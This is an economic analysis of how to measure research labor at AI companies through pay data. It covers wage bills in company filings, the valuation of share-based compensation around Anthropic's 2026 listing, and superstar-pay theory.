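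A subsidiary can also be a poor guide to its parent, for example when a small office is adding senior people. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock-based compensation across OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee, for a workforce of roughly 4,000. That makes about $6 billion for 2025, compared with the roughly $4.4 billion The Information had reported for 2024. Share expense for the group therefore rose by a little over a third, while staff costs at the British arm more than quadrupled. Share awards per person were also higher in Britain, at around $2 million.

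Staff and related costs at DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, were about £105 million in 2016, when it had roughly 400 employees, or about £260,000 each. They rose to about £200 million in 2017, £400 million in 2018 and £470 million in 2019, an average increase of about 65% a year. Anthropic's wage bill later grew by more in a single year than DeepMind's staff costs had over those three years.

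DeepMind's accounts have become less useful as a measure of Google's AI research. In 2023, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, many of whose members work in the United States. The British accounts cover only the British company, so someone who moves from London to California is no longer counted, even if they stay on the same project. Exchange rates can also change the reported cost of pay. If Google sets a researcher's share award in dollars and the pound falls by 10% against the dollar, the award rises by about 11% in the British accounts.

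### US nonprofit filings

American nonprofits publish an annual tax return, Form 990, which lists their total spending on pay, their number of employees, and the names and pay of their officers and highest-paid employees. No other public record shows the pay of named AI researchers.

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit when it started. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in 2018 that it employed 52 people in 2016 and spent more than $7 million on salaries and benefits. That averages about $135,000 per person, but well over a third of the total went to two well-known researchers. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, received more than $1.9 million, and Ian Goodfellow received more than $800,000.

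If OpenAI had replaced Sutskever with an ordinary employee, its wage bill would have dropped by about a quarter with no change in headcount. Whether research input would have dropped as much depends on Sutskever's contribution, which the tax return doesn't measure.

The form's employee count includes everyone who worked at the organization at any time in the year. When an organization is still hiring its first staff, this overstates average headcount and makes pay per person look lower than it was. The record is also short, because in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved most of its staff there, so its nonprofit filings no longer showed what researchers earned.

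### Visa applications, job advertisements and pay websites

The records described so far give totals for a whole company. Three others give pay for particular jobs, so researchers can be looked at separately, but none of the three measures pay in shares well.

An American employer that wants to hire a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa has to tell the Department of Labor what it will pay, and the department publishes the applications with job titles and locations. Business Insider examined filings from early 2025 and found average salaries of about $390,000 for 14 technical staff at Anthropic and about $290,000 for 29 at OpenAI. These figures cover only base salary. Anthropic's average cost per person, across all staff, was about $0.9 million a year in the first half of 2025. Unless its technical staff earned less than its average employee, the visa records left out more than half of their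 pay.

The applications also cover only foreign workers, who may differ in age and seniority from the rest of the staff. An application doesn't always lead to a hire, and one worker may need several over the years. With only 14 applications, a few senior people could change the average a lot. The data are therefore more useful for checking whether a salary estimate is reasonable than for measuring growth.

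California has required most employers to state a salary range in job advertisements since 2023, and several other states have similar laws. Advertisements distinguish research engineers from sales managers, and sometimes junior researchers from senior ones, so they could supply the relative pay that a composition index needs. But they describe vacancies rather than staff. A company may advertise one job to hire ten people, or recruit its highest-paid researchers without advertising.

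Leaving out shares also distorts comparisons between grades. Suppose a junior researcher earns a salary of $250,000 and a senior one earns $500,000, a ratio of two to one. If shares make up half of the junior researcher's total compensation and four-fifths of the senior researcher's, their totals are $500,000 and $2.5 million, a ratio of five to one. An index weighted by advertised salaries would then give too little weight to growth in the number of senior staff.

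Levels.fyi and similar websites collect salary, bonus and share awards from employees, along with their job and grade. These data are the closest to what a composition index requires, but people choose whether to report. Someone with a new offer may be more likely to visit the site than someone who has been in the same job for years, and new offers are often higher than the pay of existing staff. A company with a few hundred researchers may have only a handful of reports for each grade, so the median can change from year to year because different people reported. If the company has no public share price, each report also depends on how the employee or the site values the shares.

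### What the totals add up to

The table lists the company totals. Anthropic's headcounts for 2025 and 2026 are averages that assume steady growth. Half-year and quarterly costs per person are converted to a yearly rate.

| Company and period | Headcount | Wage bill | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (nonprofit), 2016 | 52 | over $7 million | about $0.13 million |
| DeepMind, 2016 | about 400 | about £105 million | about £0.26 million |
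| Anthropic, 2023 | 178 | over $82 million | over $0.46 million |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 940 at year end | at most $0.9 billion | unknown |
| OpenAI UK, 2024 | unknown | £60.7 million | unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | about 1,200 | $0.54 billion | about $0.9 million |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | about 1,600 | about $1.8 billion (1.1 to 3.7) | about $1.1 million (0.7 to 2.3) |
| OpenAI UK, 2025 | 110 | £258 million | £2.35 million |
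| OpenAI group, 2025, shares only | about 4,000 | about $6 billion | about $1.5 million |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about 3,300 | $3.15 billion | about $1.9 million |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | about 4,700 | $1.7 billion | about $1.45 million |

The average cost of an employee at a leading AI company has clearly risen severalfold since 2016. The table is much less reliable for ranking companies. The average employee at OpenAI's British arm cost more than twice as much as the average Anthropic employee in 2025, but the OpenAI figure covers 110 people in London, while the Anthropic figure covers the whole company. The two companies may also record share expenses at different times. Comparisons within one company are safer, though changes from one quarter to the next can still be misleading.

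### Separating researchers from everyone else

The most serious defect is that nearly all these totals mix researchers with sales, legal, finance and other staff. What matters for measuring growth is whether the mix changes:

growth of research wage bill = growth of total wage bill + growth of research's share of it

Mixing research pay with other pay does no harm if research's share of the total is constant, which is roughly what Whitfill and Wu assumed. But a laboratory that starts selling products has to hire people to sell and support them, so research's share is likely to fall.

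OpenAI's British accounts give a separate figure for research and development costs. Those costs rose from £48.2 million in 2024 to £117.8 million in 2025, a factor of 2.4, while staff costs rose by a factor of 4.25. Even if research costs consisted entirely of pay, they would have fallen from 79% of staff costs to 46%. The company attributes its growth to sales and marketing as well as research. These shares are rough, because research costs may include things other than pay and the accounts may treat share awards differently in the two figures. Still, using total staff costs to measure growth in research at this subsidiary could easily have overstated it by more than half.

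The change in the mix of staff at Anthropic is harder to see. 梁 reports that the company's selling expenses rose 2,540% in the first half of 2026. Some of that increase probably reflects the cost of selling through cloud companies, which bring in almost half of revenue, so it doesn't mean that sales staff grew 26-fold. But with a rise that large, the mix of staff is unlikely to have stayed constant.

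To estimate the effect, one needs research's share of the headcount, h, and the ratio of researchers' average pay to everyone else's, k. Research's share of the wage bill is then:

s = h·k / (h·k + 1 − h)

Suppose researchers earn three times as much as other employees, and their share of the staff falls from 40% to 30%. Their share of the wage bill then falls from 67% to 56%. If that had happened at Anthropic between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, its research wage bill would have grown 4.9-fold instead of 5.9-fold. Even if nobody's pay had changed, average pay would have fallen by 11% because most new employees were in lower-paid jobs. A rise in average pay at a company that is adding sales staff may therefore understate the rise in researchers' pay.

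Some prospectuses give the number of staff in research and development. The share was about three-quarters at two Chinese AI companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, MiniMax (385 employees in September 2025) and Z.ai (883 employees in June 2025). This is a useful starting value for h, but both companies were much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI and at an earlier stage of building a sales force. Applying their share to an American company would probably overstate its research staff.

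Another approach is to count researchers using professional profiles, author lists on papers or job titles, and multiply the number in each group by an estimate of its pay. This avoids the mixing problem but introduces others. OpenAI and Anthropic give many employees the title "member of technical staff", so the title doesn't show whether someone designs training methods or builds a billing system. Author lists leave out researchers whose work the company keeps secret. It is also unclear which work counts as research, because an engineer who keeps a large computing cluster running may do more for the next model than someone with "research" in their title.

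Until companies publish better figures, it makes sense to report research wage growth as a range. The upper end is the growth if research kept its share of the wage bill, and the lower end is the growth if that share fell by as much as seems plausible. For Anthropic between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, a fall as steep as the one at OpenAI's British arm would reduce growth from 5.9-fold to about 3.4-fold.

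A new American accounting rule will require listed companies to show how much employee pay each of their main expense lines includes, starting with financial years that begin after December 15, 2026. Companies with a separate research and development line will then disclose research pay directly, with the first annual figures due in early 2028. The rule may be less useful for Anthropic, which reports personnel costs as a single total.

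## Putting a value on pay in shares

Shares made up about two-thirds of recorded staff costs at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 and at OpenAI's British arm in 2025. Each wage bill therefore depends heavily on how the company values a share, and valuations of the same award can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Four values for one award

Suppose a company hires a researcher in January and promises 400,000 shares, of which 100,000 vest at the end of each of the next four years. If a share is worth $10 on the day of the promise, the award has a grant-date fair value of $4 million, or $1 million a year over the four years.

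During the first year, the company's value rises tenfold and the share price reaches $100. If the price stays there, the researcher receives shares worth $10 million each December for the same work.

The researcher may keep the shares after they vest. If the price drops to $60 and the researcher sells then, each year's shares bring in $6 million.

Another possible value is the amount of cash the researcher would have accepted instead of the shares when the company made the offer. Someone who dislikes risk or wants to buy a house might have taken $600,000 a year.

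| Valuation | Date that sets the value | Value per year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Grant-date fair value | Day of the offer | $1 million |
| Value on vesting | Each vesting date | $10 million |
| Value when sold | Day of the sale | $6 million |
| Cash the employee would have accepted | Day of the offer | $0.6 million |

Company accounts normally use the grant-date value. American payroll records use the value on vesting, because employers report restricted shares as wages when the employee receives them. News stories about staff wealth usually use the latest market price. Two sources can therefore give correct figures for the same person's pay that differ tenfold.

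Meta's share price fell by 64% in 2022 and almost tripled in 2023. Measuring labor by the value of vesting shares would therefore have shown Meta losing much of its research effort in one year and regaining it in the next, even if the same people had worked there throughout.

### What the accounts record

The American rule for valuing pay in shares is Topic 718 of the Financial Accounting Standards Board's standards. The international standard, IFRS 2, works in much the same way. A company estimates an award's fair value on the grant date and records that amount as an expense over the period the employee has to work to earn it. Later changes in the share price don't affect the expense. If the employee leaves early, the company reverses the expense it recorded for shares that never vested.

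The fair value of a restricted share is normally the share price. Companies value an option with a formula such as Black–Scholes, which takes into account the share price, the exercise price (what the holder pays for the share), interest rates, how long employees are likely to wait before buying, and how much the share price fluctuates. An option to buy at today's price has value even though using it today would bring in nothing, because the price may rise and the holder never has to buy at a loss.

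Other parts of a company's accounts do change with its current value. Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes most of it to the rising value of the company's convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares. A rise in the value of shares already promised to employees does not increase personnel costs in this way.

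There are two exceptions. If a company will pay an award in cash, it must revalue the award at each reporting date, so a rising share price does increase the wage bill. Payroll tax also depends on the shares' value when they vest. American employers owe 1.45% in Medicare tax, which comes to $145,000 on shares worth $10 million at vesting.

A private company's shares have no market price, so the company relies on an appraisal. Appraisers usually value employees' ordinary shares below the price that investors pay, because investors get extra rights and ordinary shares are hard to sell. The gap tends to narrow as a stock market listing approaches. If the appraisal rises from 50% of the investors' price to 90%, the recorded value of each newly awarded share rises by 80%, even if investors are paying the same as before.

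A company may also spread the expense unevenly in its accounts. When an award vests in installments, the company can treat each installment as a separate award. The first year's expense then includes all of the first installment, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. For the $4 million award, the yearly expenses are $2.08 million, $1.08 million, $0.58 million and $0.25 million. A company that uses this method and then stops hiring will report falling pay per person, even though it hasn't cut anyone's pay.

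### Awards that wait for a listing

At many private companies, restricted shares vest only if the employee stays and the company lists its shares or finds a buyer. Employees generally owe income tax when the shares vest, so without the second condition they could owe tax on shares they had no way to sell. American companies record no expense for these awards until the listing or sale is probable, and in practice accountants don't treat a listing as probable until it happens. The company then records all at once the expense for work already done.

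Suppose the researcher's $4 million award has this condition and the company lists after three years. The company records no expense for the award in those three years, then $3.75 million in the quarter it lists and $0.25 million over the final year. These amounts follow from the installment method, which the company has to use for awards of this kind. Uber recorded $3.9 billion of stock-based compensation in the second quarter of 2019, when it listed, mostly from awards like these.

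Anthropic has warned of a similar charge. Gerut (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that each founder held 639,500 restricted shares (formally, restricted stock units) that would vest only after the listing. If the company accounted for these awards in the usual way, its earlier personnel costs excluded them and so understated pay.

An analyst can repair the series by ignoring the expense line. American companies that publish full accounts disclose how many awards they granted each year and the average grant-date value. The analyst can spread those amounts over the vesting period:

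share pay in year t = Σ (value of a year's grants) / (years to vest), summed over grants still vesting in year t

Suppose a company grants $400 million in awards at the start of year 1, $800 million at the start of year 2 and $1.6 billion at the start of year 3, all vesting evenly over four years. Share pay is then $100 million in year 1, $300 million in year 2 and $700 million in year 3. If no award could vest until the company listed its shares at the end of year 3, the company would instead report no share pay in the first two years and about $1.84 billion in the third. The analyst should also subtract awards that people gave up by leaving.

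### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Its final prospectus gives 1.774 billion shares under option and 1.027 billion restricted stock units. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies both by $83 to get $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. Personnel costs, by contrast, were running at roughly $1.3 million per employee a year.

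The $43.9 million in awards built up over several years, while the $1.3 million is a yearly amount, so the 34-fold difference between them doesn't mean that the accounts understate pay by that factor.

Much of the stock is also pay for work that employees haven't done yet. The restricted stock units were worth $85.2 billion at the listing price, and EconoTimes notes that their holders had not yet met the service condition. The pool leaves out shares that employees already owned outright or had sold, so it doesn't measure everything they had already earned either.

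Option holders have to pay to get their shares, but this makes little difference. The average exercise price was $2.91, so buying all the shares would cost about $5.2 billion. Subtracting that reduces the average to $42.9 million per employee.

Dividing by the current staff may matter more, since some option holders may have left. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, says that both current and former employees gained. The average is also far from what a typical employee held. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, which would leave almost half the staff below that level. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, reports that at least 400 early hires held $100 million or more.

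The exercise price shows roughly how much of the options' value came from later increases in the share price. American tax rules penalize options with an exercise price below the share's value on the grant date, so companies normally set the two equal. If Anthropic did so, its shares were worth $2.91 on average when it granted these options. An option can't be worth more than the share it buys, so the whole pool was worth at most $5.2 billion at grant. At $83 a share, the holders' gain was about $142 billion, at least 96% of which came after Anthropic had made the offers.

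The same effect appears in the 2025 stock and options of Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president. Gerut reports that the prospectus values this equity at about $13 million, and that it would be worth about $330 million if the company were worth $2 trillion. At the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, it would be worth roughly $250 million, or 19 times the recorded value.

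At the closing price of $97.17 on the first day of trading, the pool was worth over $270 billion, according to Cameron. The day's rise added about $7.5 million per employee, equal to nearly six years of recorded personnel costs.

A fairer comparison uses yearly amounts on both sides. If the restricted stock units vest evenly over four years and the share price stays at $83, employees will receive $21.3 billion a year, or about $4 million each, not counting salaries and options. That is three times their recorded yearly cost, which is still a large difference but much smaller than 34-fold.

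### When employees can sell

Before a company lists its shares, employees can usually sell theirs only in a tender offer arranged by the company, where investors or the company itself buy shares at a set price. Anthropic arranged one for $5–6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* says that outside investors bought the shares, and that current and former employees with at least a year at the company could take part. Because the money came from investors, the sale did not necessarily raise personnel costs. If a company buys the shares itself for more than their fair value, the accounting rule treats the excess as pay.

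Anthropic's valuation had reached $965 billion by June 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026). If the number of shares had stayed the same, the $350 billion valuation would have put the price at about $19 a share. An employee who sold at that price got less than a quarter of the listing price. If we measured labor by sale value, a colleague with an identical award who waited and sold at the listing price would count as more than four times as much labor.

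Even after the listing, employees couldn't sell all their shares at the market price. Fore reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company published its 2026 earnings. To avoid insider trading, Anthropic had also considered making all employees sell through plans that fix the dates or prices in advance, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Sale values therefore reflect company restrictions and each person's finances as well as the share price, which makes them the worst of the four for measuring labor.

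### Rising valuations and later hires

If we value shares when they vest, a rising valuation inflates measured labor. For example, suppose a lab has 100 researchers in year 1, each with a four-year award worth $4 million at $10 a share. The first installment vests at that price. In year 2 the price is $100, and the lab hires 100 more equally good researchers. It again offers $4 million each, so each new researcher gets 40,000 shares instead of 400,000.

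Research labor has doubled, and so has share pay at grant-date values, from $100 million to $200 million. At vesting values, share pay has risen from $100 million to $1.1 billion, because each of the original researchers now receives $10 million a year and each newcomer receives $1 million. Measured by vesting values, labor appears to have grown elevenfold, and an early hire counts as much as ten equally good newcomers.

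The grant-date value avoids this error because it is what the employer knowingly offered. The lab decided that a researcher was worth $1 million a year in shares, not $10 million.

A lab that keeps an early hire gives up $10 million a year in shares, since it could dismiss that person and keep the unvested shares. But this is weak evidence that their work is worth that much, because employers rarely reconsider awards when the share price moves. If they did, recruits would stop trusting promises of shares. The games company Zynga tried something similar before its 2011 listing, when, according to the Wall Street Journal, it told some employees to give back unvested shares or lose their jobs. The company drew heavy criticism.

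A more serious problem is that later hires may get at least as many shares as earlier ones. If the lab had offered the newcomers 400,000 shares each, share pay would have risen to $1.1 billion at grant-date values too. Large listed technology companies usually set awards in dollars and convert them to shares at a recent price, but young companies often offer a fixed number of options. The Amodeis' awards grew as Anthropic's valuation rose, from roughly 3 million shares each at most in 2025, judging by Gerut's figures, to about 4.3 million each in 2026. If a share was worth about $19 in February 2026, that month's awards alone were worth up to $74 million each. Founders' awards are weak evidence of what ordinary researchers are offered, but these show that grant-date values can rise with the share price.

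Grant-date values also become outdated. Suppose the going rate for the same quality of researcher triples, and a lab doubles its research staff by offering newcomers $3 million a year in shares. The early hires' awards still count as $1 million a year, so recorded share pay quadruples while labor doubles, and each newcomer counts as much as three early hires. For a composition index, the solution is to value everyone in a grade at the company's current offer for that grade. The two groups then have equal weight, and measured labor doubles.

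Finally, the employer may not believe the recorded value. Founders who expect the share price to rise tenfold may think they are giving away far more than $4 million, and would probably rather pay in cash if they had enough. A young company may have no choice, but Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit in September 2026, according to Nolan, and still paid its staff mostly in shares. It may have wanted to give people a reason to stay, but it probably didn't think its shares were worth many times their recorded value.

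### What the shares are worth to employees

The same share can be worth less to an employee than to an investor. The employee often has most of their wealth in one company and may be unable to sell for years, while an investor can hold small stakes in many companies.

Suppose an employee has $1 million in savings and receives shares that have a one-in-ten chance of being worth $10 million and are otherwise worth nothing. Their average value is $1 million. If every doubling of wealth matters equally to the employee, the cash they would accept instead, in millions of dollars, is:

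e^(0.1 · ln 11) − 1 = 0.27

They would therefore trade the shares for about $270,000. With $10 million in savings, they would want about $720,000, because losing the shares would matter less.

Lisa Meulbroek's *The Efficiency of Equity-Linked Compensation* (2001) estimates that managers with all their wealth in their employer's stock would value their options at about 70% of what the options cost the company at New York Stock Exchange firms, and 53% at internet companies. These estimates come from a model, while William Silber's *Discounts on Restricted Stock* (1991) uses actual sales. On average, investors paid about 34% less than the market price for shares they could not freely resell for two years, though part of the discount may have reflected doubts about the companies that sold the shares.

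Surveys of employees suggest the opposite. Frank Hodge, Shivaram Rajgopal and Terry Shevlin found in 2009 that managers, on average, valued options at more than the standard formula does. Optimists may also be more likely to join a company that pays in shares. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, so it presumably meets applicants who are counting on a rise. It is therefore unclear whether AI researchers value their shares above or below the recorded cost.

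This uncertainty moderately affects the weights for different grades. The junior researcher in the earlier example earns $500,000, half of it in shares, and the senior one earns $2.5 million, four-fifths of it in shares. If both value their shares at 53% of cost, the ratio of senior to junior pay falls from 5 to 4.1. If the shares vest at ten times their original value, the ratio rises to 7.5.

A constant discount wouldn't affect measured growth in share pay, but the discount probably shrinks when a company goes public. If employees valued their shares at 60% of the company's cost before it went public and 90% afterward, their measured share pay would rise by half, even if the company's cost and the employees' work stayed the same.

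### The value to use for research input

The grant-date value is the best of the four for measuring research input. Pay weighting assumes that employers compare what one researcher costs with what another would add, and the grant-date value is the closest available record of that cost at the time of the choice. The cash equivalent better explains why someone accepts a job, and vesting and sale values better measure employees' wealth.

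The expense a company records for share awards is not always a good measure of what employees earn in shares that year. A series for research labor should spread each award evenly over the years in which the employee earns it, including awards that depend on the company going public. Current offers are better than old awards for weighting different grades of staff.

Even then, a rise in a company's typical award from $4 million to $12 million is evidence of better researchers only to the extent that pay follows contribution.

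## When pay matches a researcher's contribution

The argument that pay reflects contribution begins with competition between employers. Suppose a researcher adds $5 million a year to a company's profits and earns $2 million. A rival that would gain as much could offer $3 million and still come out ahead, so the bidding should continue until the researcher earns close to $5 million. If that money comes from research progress, each person's pay is

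w = v · m

where m is the person's marginal research contribution and v is what a unit of progress is worth to the employer. For two people with the same v, the ratio of their pay equals the ratio of their contributions.

### What the argument assumes

Employers must be able to estimate m before they make an offer. Freethink's *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era* compares AI companies with employers in sport, finance and film, who can roughly calculate the return on a star. A sports team can estimate how a player will affect its results, and how better results will affect ticket sales and sponsorship. Even in these industries, estimates can be badly wrong. Johnny Depp earned $20 million for *The Lone Ranger*, which lost Disney $160 million. An AI company faces a harder calculation because it must guess how one person's ideas will affect a model and how that model will affect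 revenue years later.

Mistakes in individual researchers' pay matter less when pay is added up. If a company overpays half its researchers by 30% and underpays the other half by 30%, its total wage bill may still be about right. But errors that all employers share, such as overrating anyone who worked at one famous lab, don't cancel out.

At least two employers also need to value the researcher about equally. Pay rises only to what the second-highest bidder would offer, so if one company gains far more from hiring the researcher than its rivals would, it can pay much less than the researcher contributes.

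Finally, v has to be the same for everyone in the comparison. This is most plausible for two people who work on the same models at the same company in the same year. It fails if one of them is valuable partly for attracting investors or other recruits. It also fails across years, because v rises with a company's revenue. If a company's user base triples in a year, an efficiency gain that saved $10 million of computing last year could save $30 million this year, and everyone's pay could triple while their contributions stay the same.

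### Gains for one company and progress for the field

A researcher can be worth a lot to one company without adding much to the field. In Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), Anson Ho points out that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. If a researcher knows that a $50 million experiment failed, a rival that was about to try it could save $50 million by hiring that person. There is some gain, because the rival can spend the money on something else, but the field already had the knowledge.

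Races between companies can have a similar effect. If releasing a model a month before a competitor wins $1 billion of business, a researcher who saves a month is worth up to $1 billion to the company, but the world only gets the model a month sooner. Ho compares this with high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society.

Pay can also understate what a researcher adds to the field. In 2017, eight authors at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Other companies built their products on it, and according to Freethink, researchers now also use it for protein folding and weather forecasting. Google had no reason to pay the authors for what its competitors gained.

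In estimates of r, the contribution that pay should match depends on whose progress the numerator measures. If A is the efficiency of one company's software, knowledge that a recruit brings from a rival helps explain why A rose. If A is the efficiency of the best software anywhere, the industry already had that knowledge, so a pay rise that reflects its value to the new employer isn't additional research input.

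### The superstar effect

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in talent can produce large differences in pay. Suppose each listener would pay 10 cents more for a recording by the better of two singers. With 1,000 listeners, the better singer can earn $100 more. With 100 million listeners, the same difference in talent can earn her $10 million more.

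Besides a large audience, the superstar effect requires that quantity be a poor substitute for quality, as it is in music, where several mediocre concerts don't add up to a great one. If two average workers could always replace one excellent worker, no employer would pay the excellent one more than twice the average wage.

Rosen assumed that stars are at least somewhat more talented than their competitors. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, notes that economists disagree about how talent relates to success in the arts. Adler's own theory is that people enjoy following artists whom others also follow, so a star can emerge from a group of equally talented performers. Something similar could happen in research if employers compete for the best-known author of a paper and overlook coauthors who did as much work.

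In 2008, the economists Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, applied Rosen's idea to chief executives. In their model, a better executive raises a company's value by a certain percentage, so the same talent is worth more at a larger company. The largest companies therefore outbid the others for the best people. In the version that best fits their data, companies bid until

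extra pay for a slightly better executive = C · S · (extra talent)

where S is the company's value and C is the effect of talent on that value.

They then used pay records to work out how much chief executives differ in talent. In 2004, the company ranked 250th in the United States was worth $25 billion, and the median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.3 million. If that company had replaced its chief executive with the best one in the country for a year, at no extra cost, its value would have risen by only 0.016%, or about $4 million. Yet in the model the best executive earns 530% more than the 250th company's executive, a difference of about $44 million. The 250th company would lose money by matching that pay, but the small improvement is worth the money to a much larger company.

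This calculation uses the market's estimate of talent, which is based on noisy evidence such as past results. Gabaix and Landier think the true differences in talent are surely greater. But the result is discouraging for someone using pay to measure labor, because employers can pay one person six times as much as another whom they consider almost equally good.

The model also applies to changes over time. Between 1980 and 2003, the market value of the largest 500 American companies rose sixfold after inflation, and so did the pay of their chief executives. Gabaix and Landier show that growth in company size could explain the whole increase in pay, with no change in talent. If we had measured executive labor by dividing executives' pay by an ordinary graduate's wage, we would have found that it grew severalfold over that period.

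Comparing companies in a single year would not reveal this. In the model, pay depends on both the size of the executive's own company, S, and the size of a typical large company, S\*:

w = D · S\*^(2/3) · S^(1/3)

D is a constant. A company eight times as large as another pays its chief executive only twice as much, but if every company becomes eight times as large, pay rises eightfold. This is because a company that grows alone only has to outbid rivals that haven't grown, while growth across all companies also raises the rivals' offers.

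The theory fits the period after 1970 much better than the decades before it. Executive pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970. One explanation Gabaix and Landier suggest is that companies then promoted their own managers instead of recruiting from each other, so there was little bidding to connect pay with company size. In their model, pay at all companies also roughly doubles if 10% of companies decide to pay twice as much as others of their size. A general rise in pay is therefore weak evidence even that the work has become more valuable.

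### Superstar pay in AI research

Epoch AI's essay puts annual pay for AI researchers at roughly $50,000 for postdocs, typically around $1 million for researchers at leading labs, and more than $30 million for superstars at those labs. Superstars thus earn about 600 times as much as postdocs and more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. Ho calls these ballpark estimates. The figures for academics come from surveys, and those for ordinary lab researchers come from employees' reports on Levels.fyi. The figure for superstars comes from news reports, so it is probably the least reliable.

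Ho argues that the pay gap would be large even if superstars were only slightly better than other researchers, because AI research meets both conditions for the superstar effect. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and they all use the same handful of models, so one improvement can reach everyone. For comparison, Ho cites American wage data in which an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor. The ratio is 1.4 for truck drivers, who can each make only one delivery at a time.

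A large market raises the value of every researcher's work, though, so it can't explain the differences between them without the other condition, that quantity can't replace quality. Ho thinks this condition holds in AI because labs have limited computing. If a lab can run ten large experiments at a time, for example, a superstar would get useful insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers wouldn't help much, because they would all get insights from the same two.

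The superstar in this example is only one and a half times as good as the very good researcher, measured by number of insights. But if the lab already employs a very good researcher, a second one adds nothing, while the superstar adds one insight. The ratio of their marginal contributions is then far larger than the ratio of their abilities. A superstar's pay could therefore match their marginal contribution exactly and still be a very poor guide to their ability.

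A second superstar would also add nothing if both found the same three insights. Ho mentions a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers independently search the same pool of ideas, and the value of each additional researcher of the same quality falls exponentially. Real researchers probably overlap less, because they think differently from one another and can divide up the work. Still, a lab's tenth star is likely to add less than its first.

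Star researchers can also affect what their colleagues contribute. An expert told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that even a very talented team needs cohesion, and that public contests for expensive recruits can make existing staff feel undervalued. If some of those staff leave, the recruit's net contribution is smaller than the value of the recruit's own work.

Some of the pay gap may nevertheless reflect large differences in ability. Research takes several skills, such as inventing algorithms and running large clusters of chips, and their effects may multiply. Someone who is 25% better than a colleague at each of five skills would then be about three times as productive. Ho knows of no good way to measure researcher quality. Tests such as RE-Bench, from the AI evaluator METR, consist of small, separate tasks that require little coordination with other people.

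The cause of the pay gap matters for forecasts of AI progress. If superstars earn 100 times as much because they are 100 times as good, AI systems that imitate them might speed up research far more than systems that imitate average researchers, but the advantage could be much smaller if most of the gap comes from the superstar effect. Ho doubts that many people's belief in an intelligence explosion depends on the cause. The cause matters more for pay weighting, which would count one superstar as 100 researchers in either case.

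Ho also expects superstar pay to keep rising, as more people use AI and as good judgment becomes more valuable to researchers who manage large numbers of AI agents. The best researchers might then earn over $100 million a year.

### The same researcher with a bigger budget

Suppose a researcher is slightly better than the next-best hire at choosing experiments, so that a lab's research budget produces 1% more. With a budget of $1 billion, matching that gain without the researcher would take about $10 million of additional experiments. The lab should therefore be willing to pay the researcher up to $10 million more than the next-best hire. With a budget of $10 billion, the same 1% is worth $100 million, although the researcher's ability hasn't changed.

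The researcher's pay may rise by less than this, because one person may find it harder to influence ten times as many experiments. If the researcher's value grew only with the square root of the budget, for example, it would rise from $10 million to about $32 million. Pay may also rise by less if just one lab's budget had grown, since that lab would only have to outbid rivals to whom the researcher was still worth $10 million.

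AI companies compare pay with their computing budgets. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told The Information that high pay for the best researchers was "still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centers. The technology writer Siegler found this reasonable because a company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on computing needs people who can use it well. More computing may also hold pay down a little. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Zuckerberg has said that having "the most compute per researcher" helps Meta attract the best people, and some of them might accept less money to have that computing power.

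The $100 million researcher's marginal contribution is ten times that of the $10 million one, but only because the first has ten times as much computing to direct. The lab with the bigger budget would lose ten times as much useful research if the researcher left. That is a reasonable case for counting the $100 million researcher as more labor, but research input already includes the extra computing.

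To see the size of the error, suppose a lab spends $1 billion on computing and employs 200 ordinary researchers at $1 million each and five stars at $11 million each. The next year, it spends $10 billion on computing at unchanged prices and keeps the same staff. Ordinary researchers' pay stays at $1 million, and each star's pay rises to $101 million.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
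| Computing | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10 |
| Number of researchers | 205 | 205 | 1 |
| Wage bill | $255 million | $705 million | 2.8 |
| Research input, counting labor by people | | | 7.3 |
| Research input, counting labor by the wage bill | | | 8.4 |

The last two rows are Törnqvist indexes of computing and labor, with an average labor share of about 13%. Measuring labor by headcount correctly attributes all the growth to computing. Using the wage bill instead makes research input 15% higher, because it counts the additional experiments twice, once as computing and again in the higher pay of the people who choose them. The error would be larger at a lab that spent a larger share of its budget on staff.

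The wage bill is not a good substitute for data on computing either. In this example, pay rises 2.8-fold while computing rises tenfold.

A composition index avoids the double counting because raises for the same staff change only the index's weights. The stars' weight rises from 22% to 72% of the wage bill, which is correct if their higher pay reflects what they can do with the additional computing.

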